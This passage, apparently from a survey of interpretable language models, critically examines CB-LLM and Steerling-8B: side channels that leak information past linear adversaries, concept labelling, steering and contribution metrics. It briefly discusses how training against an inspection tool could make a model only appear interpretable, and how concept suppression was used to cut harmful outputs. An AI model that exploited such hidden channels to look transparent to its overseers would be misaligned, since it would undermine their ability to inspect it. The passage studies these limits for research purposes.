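Information can remain in a model even when an adversary can do no better than guess it. Elazar and Goldberg showed this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained a model to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding a proxy for the writer's race from an adversary. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49 percent, about chance. They then froze the model and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary, which reached 56 percent on the same tweets and 59.7 percent on new ones. In other settings, new classifiers reached up to 63 percent. This is one form of the general problem with training against a probe.

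CB-LLM's adversary is weaker than theirs because it is linear. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) points out that removal methods protect only against a specific class of classifiers. A linear adversary is not sufficient here, even though the layer that turns u into logits is also linear. Suppose, as an invented example, that u is a single number, which is 4 or −4 equally often in sports news and always 0 in business news. If the two topics are equally common, a linear classifier can do no better than give each a probability of 50 percent every time, because the average of u is 0 for both. If the logits are u for "goal", −u for "match" and 2 for "profit", the model gives either "goal" or "match" a probability of 88 percent in sports news, and gives "profit" 79 percent in business news. The side channel then determines the topic without using the concepts, and the linear adversary can't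 detect it.

The steering results suggest that CB-LLM doesn't do this on a large scale, but nobody has reported training a stronger classifier on its side channel to check. Even a perfect adversary would remove only the information that the concepts already cover. Debot and Marra make this point more generally, arguing that separating the two channels stops the side channel from repeating the concepts but doesn't reduce the model's reliance on the side channel's other information.

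### From four topics to general text

With only four concepts, "everything else" covers nearly all of language. In the football example, the sports concept may raise "Bears" and "Cubs" equally, leaving the choice between them entirely to u. CB-LLM's classifier sends every prediction through named concepts, but its generator also uses u, so the generator is interpretable by construction only for the part of each logit that comes from c. Sun and colleagues don't report how large that part is, or how much the next-token loss rises when c is removed, so we don't know how much the concepts contribute to the generator's predictions.

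The experiments also avoid much of what makes general text difficult. Each model was trained on a single dataset of at most 100,000 texts, each with exactly one label. The concept loss favors one concept over the others, which suits a news story on a single topic but not an article about a football club's finances, which covers both sports and business. The method also works on other base models, though not equally well. Steering on news scored 0.90 with Llama-2-13B, the largest tested, but only 0.62 with Mistral-7B.

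Sun and colleagues suggest that their automatic scoring, which provided concepts for classification, could also provide them for generation. This would allow hundreds of concepts, but the classifier's "valet service" and "podcasts" show that such labels can fit the text poorly. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which classifies text, replaces the fixed list with unnamed concept dimensions learned at several layers, so people have to interpret them after training. Madsen and colleagues kept the names and labelled enough text to train a generator with more than 33,000 concepts.

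Adding more concepts to the list would still not explain how the network recognises them. The transformer that weights a Backpack's senses is unexplained in the same way. If CB-LLM's chatbot mistakes a question about killing a computer process for a threat, the user can see and correct the mistake, but would need post-hoc analysis to find out why the model made it.

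## Steerling-8B: a concept layer trained from the start at scale

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, has more than 33,000 named concepts, compared with at most 14 in CB-LLM's text generators. Its developers trained it from scratch with a concept layer in place, on 1.35 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, and released the weights in February 2026. According to Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), users can trace any passage the model writes to words in the prompt, to concepts and to training data. Madsen and colleagues later described the model in full, including what went wrong in training it.

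### Atlas, a library of 33,732 concepts

A concept layer needs labelled text, and nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built a labelling pipeline called Atlas. It first split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, covering its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

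Next, the team turned each distinct tag into a vector that represents its meaning and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. The team used Mistral to rate the clusters for coherence, removed about 17,000, and used Mistral again to name the rest. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, and the team added 126 labels of its own for tone, demographic references and alignment.

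Finally, they trained a small annotator on 2.3 million chunks and used it to label all 11 billion in the corpus. By a rough count, this took 2 or 3 percent as much computation as training Steerling. The labels are loose. Mistral, now acting as judge, rated them 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present and 2 that the connection is weak or tangential. People who rated small samples at earlier stages of the pipeline scored them about 0.4 points higher than the judge did. Even so, a concept in training means whatever text the annotator gives that label, which will often be broader than the concept's name suggests.

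Because Mistral also wrote the names, they could in principle be fluent labels for meaningless clusters. The researchers tested this with lists of each concept's most characteristic words, ranked by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word),

which is high for words that are much more common in chunks with that label than elsewhere. Nine people saw only the word lists for 100 concepts and tried to name them. They found a recognisable concept 55 percent of the time, a borderline one 27 percent of the time, and noise in most of the remaining cases. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50, while names taken from neighbouring concepts scored 2.72 or less.

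This is good evidence that Atlas names word lists at least as well as people do, though it covers only 0.1% of the library. The evidence concerns the labelled text, so it doesn't show whether Steerling's internal concepts match their names.

### Writing by filling in blanks

Steerling is a masked diffusion model, trained to restore a random share of tokens hidden from a text. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 mask tokens, predicts all of them, keeps the prediction it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is full. Then it starts the next block. Each token can attend to its whole block, including later positions, and to all earlier blocks. Because finished blocks don't change, the model can reuse its computations on them as an ordinary language model does, whereas a standard diffusion model has to recompute the whole text at every step.

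Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly for interpretability. Masked text is normal input for the model, as it is for models that have had masked fine-tuning, so the mask token can stand for a missing word. The design also suits steering, because concepts tend to cover phrases and a model that predicts several tokens together can be steered over a whole phrase.

The scaling study shows that the concept layer also works on ordinary next-token models. The diffusion design needed its own software to serve the model, and Guide Labs' October 2026 blog post, *Inference for Interpretable Text-Diffusion Models*, covers inference.

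### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a leftover

Before computing the logits, Steerling rewrites its final hidden state h as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + k_nK_n

û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … + u_mU_m

ε = h − k̂ − û.

Each K is the direction of a known concept, which has a name from Atlas, and each k is that concept's activity, between 0 and 1. The U's are the directions of 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no names and are meant to pick up what the known ones miss. The term ε is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for each token.

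If W_y is the row of the output matrix for token y, then

logit(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y,

and the first two terms split further into one contribution per concept.

CB-LLM's single sports concept could not distinguish "Bears" from "Cubs" as the next word after "The Detroit Lions beat the Chicago". A library of 33,000 concepts can include one for American football. In an invented example, the hidden state is (2, 1), the output row for "Bears" is (2, 1), and the row for "Cubs" is (−1, 1).

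| Part | Vector | "Bears" | "Cubs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| American football: 0.8 × (1.5, 0) | (1.2, 0) | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| Chicago: 0.5 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An unknown concept: 0.6 × (1, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.3) | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Leftover | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 5.0 | −1.0 |

"Bears" leads by 6.0. American football contributes 3.6 of that lead, and Chicago contributes nothing. If we switch off the football concept and hold the other rows fixed, the logit of "Bears" falls by exactly 2.4.

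The bottom row always equals the original hidden state because the leftover makes up any difference, as it does in PRISM and in attribution graphs. The model would therefore still have written "Bears" even if the layer had wrongly classified the sentence as being about gardening.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter design, in which the layer passed on only k̂ + û, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested both versions on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the leftover, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, was about 31 percent instead of 36, and the loss was well above that of the other version throughout. They kept the leftover. The paper's main argument is that interpretability reduces performance only a little, but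 the version with a real bottleneck reduced it too much. Because predictions can bypass the concepts through the leftover, Steerling is interpretable by construction only for the part of each logit that the concepts supply.

Some of that penalty may come from how the developers save storage. Instead of storing 101,196 full directions for the unknown concepts, they compute them from two thin matrices, which confines them all to 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. The 33,732 known directions also have to overlap to fit into 4,096 dimensions, and the unknown ones are far more crowded. This contradicts the claim by Madsen and colleagues that the layer avoids superposition, though it is still useful that the layer gives overlapping directions names.

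### Four losses

The arithmetic would hold for any concepts, so training has to make them meaningful and make the model rely on them. The training objective is the sum of four losses with equal weights.

The first is the usual loss on the hidden tokens, calculated from h̄. The second is the concept loss. Atlas's labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not where, so the program calculates the probability that it occurs at least once:

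1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2)…

With activities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three masked tokens, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. If the chunk has the label, the loss for that concept is −log 0.64, or 0.45.

The third, the reconstruction loss, trains the unknown concepts to supply what the known ones would leave out if their activities matched the labels. In the football example, the known part would be (1.5, 1) with both labels fully on, which leaves a target of (0.5, 0) for the unknown part. The unknown part is (0.6, 0.3), so the squared error is 0.10. The fourth, the independence loss, penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts so that they don't carry the same information. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so this loss, like CB-LLM's linear adversary, misses nonlinear ones.

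Two other measures matter at least as much. The program randomly drops some of the leftover, 10 percent at first and 30 percent in the last stage of pretraining, so the model learns to predict without it. For much of the time, it also feeds the labelled concepts forward in place of the model's own concept predictions. This limits leakage, because the loss on the hidden tokens can't add extra information to activities that the labels have set. In a small-scale test, phasing out the labels completely during pretraining left predictions as good as before, but the score for how well the concepts' top words matched their names fell from about 3.7 out of 5 to 2.6. Because users won't supply labels, the developers did phase them out, but only at the end, and the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 3.77.

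### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces attributions that meet five conditions. An attribution is any assignment of credit for an output to words or concepts.

| Condition | What it requires | What serves it in Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The things that get credit are part of the computation | The concept layer |
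| Agreement | The attribution predicts what an intervention will do | The linear step from concepts to logits |
| Validity | Training has covered the kind of intervention used | Masked training |
| Interpretation | The descriptions are accurate | Atlas's labels and the concept loss |
| Coverage | The credited parts explain at least a set share of the output, and the rest is reported | The losses that keep the leftover small |

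The division is useful because it separates errors in the arithmetic from errors in the concept names. A concept named "sports" that also leaks information about gender can meet the first three conditions and still have a misleading name.

The conditions apply to particular questions about a model, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the whole model is understandable. The definition also lets developers choose how much coverage is enough. Agreement is exact only for changes inside the layer, as when we switched off the football concept. Steerling's word scores and its usual form of steering involve the transformer underneath, where agreement isn't guaranteed.

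### Tracing an output to words and to training text

Steerling scores the words of a prompt with integrated gradients, using the mask token's vector as the blank baseline. This is a better baseline than a vector of zeros, which has no meaning in the model. But the method averages over points between the mask and the real word. Madsen and colleagues describe these points as familiar states, although training covers only the two ends of the path and never a blend of the mask and a word such as "Chicago". Masking the word would avoid the problem. None of the paper's four interpretability measures tests the word scores.

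Ismail and colleagues apply the same method to a concept's activity instead of a logit, which shows which words activated the concept. For the football sentence, a user might learn that "Lions" activated American football and that American football raised the logit for "Bears". This chain is more informative than word scores alone, even though its first link, from word to concept, is only a score.

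Steerling's training-data feature is a search engine. While labelling the corpus, the annotator also produced a vector for each of its 11 billion chunks. When Steerling writes a chunk, a program averages the model's hidden states over it, a small network maps the average into the annotator's vector space, and the search returns the nearest training chunks. In a test of the compressed index using chunks taken from it, the search found the right chunk among its top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. The test did not measure how accurately the small network maps Steerling's hidden states.

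Madsen and colleagues state that the results show similarity, not influence, whereas PRISM at least tries to estimate influence. Even the similarity partly reflects the annotator, because Steerling never produced vectors for the stored chunks. Guide Labs' blog post *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) makes the stronger claim that outputs can be traced to the documents that shaped them, but some of its own examples don't support this. For a story about a mathematician called Dr. Sumara, the search returned a blurb for a school mystery and a description of a visit to a farm. These resemble the story in genre but are not plausible sources for it.

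### Steering, and why it needed extra training

Steerling steers towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the hidden state at every position that is still masked, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The program sets the strength so that the largest effect on any logit is the same for every concept. Subtracting a direction to suppress a concept lowers the logits of the words it favours but also raises those of the words it opposes. For example, suppressing a publishing concept made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The program therefore also lowers the logits of the favoured words directly, without changing the others.

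Madsen and colleagues tested the model after its main training run, comparing steering against a prompt that contained the concept's name and description. Mistral scored the texts for 72 concepts, giving each text up to 2 points for expressing the concept and up to 2 for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
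| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active in the layer, however strongly the researchers added their directions to the transformer's hidden states. Each concept's effect on the logits was known exactly, but the transformer hadn't been trained with these additions and often didn't respond to them. The researchers corrected this by training the model on about 400 million tokens of text, repeated four times, with concept labels on individual tokens. Two extra losses trained the model to activate an added concept and to produce its characteristic words.

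The improvement brought steering to about the level that prompting had reached on the earlier model. The combined score overstates how well both methods work because it is calculated from averages across texts. If half the texts expressed the concept perfectly but were gibberish, and the other half were fluent but off topic, both averages and the combined score would be 1, even though every text failed. Scored text by text, steering rose from 0.84 to 0.96. Because the developers trained the model to respond to added concepts, its response is now weaker evidence that it uses those directions the same way without steering.

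*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports an earlier company test that used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.02 to 0.78 but lowered the quality score from 1.63 to 1.37. The test did not compare steering with prompting, which Nguyen considers unreliable because later text can override a prompt.

Guide Labs has also tried concept control as a safety measure. On prompts asking for help with weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, it suppressed harmful concepts and copied in the concept activities of "I cannot help with that". This reduced harmful responses from 80 to 29 percent, and Guide Labs reports that it worked better than fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 examples. But copying in a refusal would also make the model refuse harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe, so a product would need a way to decide when to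 do it. The post gives no results for harmless requests.

### What the contribution score counts

Madsen and colleagues' main measure of coverage is concept contribution. For a predicted token, it is

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|).

For "Bears" in the football example, this is (2.9 + 1.5) / 5.0 = 0.88. Steerling's average on real text is 0.876, so by this measure concepts account for about 88 percent of the total and the leftover accounts for about 12 percent.

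The score counts unknown concepts, which have no names, as fully as known ones. If the known concepts had contributed 0.4 to "Bears" and the unknown one 4.0, the score would still be 0.88, although little of the logit would come from named concepts. It also ignores signs. If the known part added 5 to a logit, the unknown part subtracted 5 and the leftover added 1, the score would be 0.91, although the logit would equal the leftover. A score of 0.876 therefore doesn't show how much of a typical prediction comes from named concepts.

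A more direct test is to remove the leftover from the finished model. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is encouraging and shows that training without part of the leftover worked. But the test keeps both the known and unknown concepts. To find out how much the named concepts contribute, we would need to measure how well the model predicts with the known concepts alone.

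Some of the unknown concepts can still be interpreted. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) labels them by the words they promote, and finds concepts for British spellings, typing errors, and "you" in six languages. They scored somewhat lower than the known concepts on a measure of coherence calculated from the model, mostly 0.20 to 0.30 compared with 0.35 to 0.45, but about the same when a language model judged how crisp they were. The unknown concepts make up three-quarters of Steerling's concepts, and they have to be labelled after training, as a sparse autoencoder's features do.

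The average concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the layer detects concepts, because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. With about eight labels per chunk, as in the annotator's test, a layer that gave every concept the same small probability regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.0023. The release announcement offers better evidence, reporting that a concept present in a text scores higher than an absent one 96.2 percent of the time.

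For alignment with names, Mistral rates how well the words that each known concept most promotes match the concept's name. The average rating is 3.77 out of 5, between "partially represent" and "mostly represent". Mistral also wrote the tags, named the clusters and judged the steering, so the same error could carry through every stage. The human study supports the names as descriptions of text, but its participants did not rate the words that Steerling's concepts promote.

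### Does the cost grow with scale?

The researchers trained next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer, to measure how much the layer worsens performance. At each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes and fitted a curve to the losses to find the best size. They then fitted a power law through the best points from all four budgets. The size exponent shows how quickly the best size grows with compute, and the loss exponent shows how quickly the loss falls. The last column gives the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Ranges are 90 percent intervals.

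| Model family | Size exponent | Loss exponent | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

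(For the last size exponent, the paper's text gives 0.686 and a table in its appendix 0.503. Diffusion losses are estimates of an upper bound, so they should be compared only with each other.)

Ten times as much compute reduces an ordinary next-token model's loss by 13 percent (a factor of 10^−0.060), and reduces the loss of a model with the concept layer by 15 percent. Madsen and colleagues think the fits are biased, and don't believe the implied prediction that interpretable models would eventually overtake ordinary ones. The library has the same number of concepts at every model size, so the concept layer makes up 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model, compared with 4 percent in Steerling. The small models perform badly because too much of their capacity goes to the concept layer, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

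They conclude that the layer imposes a small, fixed performance penalty. The data are consistent with that, but the same bias makes it hard to confirm, because a handicap that shrinks with size could hide a real penalty that grows. The paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets in its appendix span a factor of about 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for those with concepts. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, and the paper doesn't compare it with an identical model without the layer.

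The study forecast Steerling's loss reasonably well. A formula with separate terms for model size and data, fitted to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61. The measured loss was 2.72, which means perplexity was about 12 percent higher than predicted. Extending a straight line would have given a prediction of 2.25.

The researchers also extrapolated the four interpretability measures, first from compute alone and then from model size and data separately.

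| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment with names (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with compute among the small models. Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling's independence loss was better than predicted, which is true under the first prediction method. The second method fits the small models better, and Steerling's loss was much worse than that method predicted. Instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, then raised the independence loss to 2.86, although contribution and alignment improved slightly.

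Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models learn the concepts more reliably and separate them more cleanly, while more data brings the concepts closer to their human labels. The post contrasts this with the usual expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. But all four measures describe the concept layer, so they would not show whether the transformer below it became harder to understand as it grew.

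### Benchmarks

Guide Labs compares Steerling with open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The first column of results is the average over seven benchmarks, and the second is the same average without GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The third covers six benchmarks for the versions tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Without GSM8K | Instruction-tuned |
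|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model comes within about 11 percent of the other models' average, roughly as the paper claims. Its lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on GSM8K, where it scored 44.4 and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. Steerling's developers had added mathematics to the last part of pretraining. After instruction tuning, the model is about 26 percent below the average. None of the comparison models is recent.

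The models differ in data and compute as well as design, so these gaps don't show how much interpretability lowers performance. Some of Steerling's weakness came from a mistake unrelated to the concept layer. During the main run, the share of hidden tokens rose to around 80 percent, which left the model little context to learn from, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak, to 29.8 percent. Training on another 150 billion tokens, with moderate masking and more mathematics and code, raised the score to 46.4 percent. A second attempt that avoided the mistake would probably do better with the same compute.

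### Do the named concepts cause anything?

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes the model as basically a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its output. It suggests that training the autoencoder to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", the forum's name for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it.

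The exact decomposition partly answers this objection. Each active concept adds a known amount to each logit, and removing the concept while holding the other terms fixed subtracts exactly that amount. Unlike the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, Steerling's concepts are terms in the sum that produces the output. The training is also less dangerous than the objection suggests because, as in CoCoMix, the labels come from outside the model and training doesn't reward it for hiding a concept. That could change if developers followed the paper's suggestion of rewarding a model based on which concepts it uses to make decisions.

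The rest of the objection still holds, because the hidden state determines the prediction before the layer divides it up. The output would be the same even if the layer attributed "Bears" to gardening. Training on labels makes such errors less likely, but the evidence that it works consists of averages, mostly from an automatic judge and all from the company that built the model.

Even a correct division starts only at the concept layer, which has 4 percent of Steerling's parameters. The transformer before it is as opaque as a Backpack's. For the Dallas question, the model might list a concept for Texas among the reasons for "Austin". But the list would not show whether the model had worked out the state first or had memorised the answer and listed Texas only because Austin is a Texan city.
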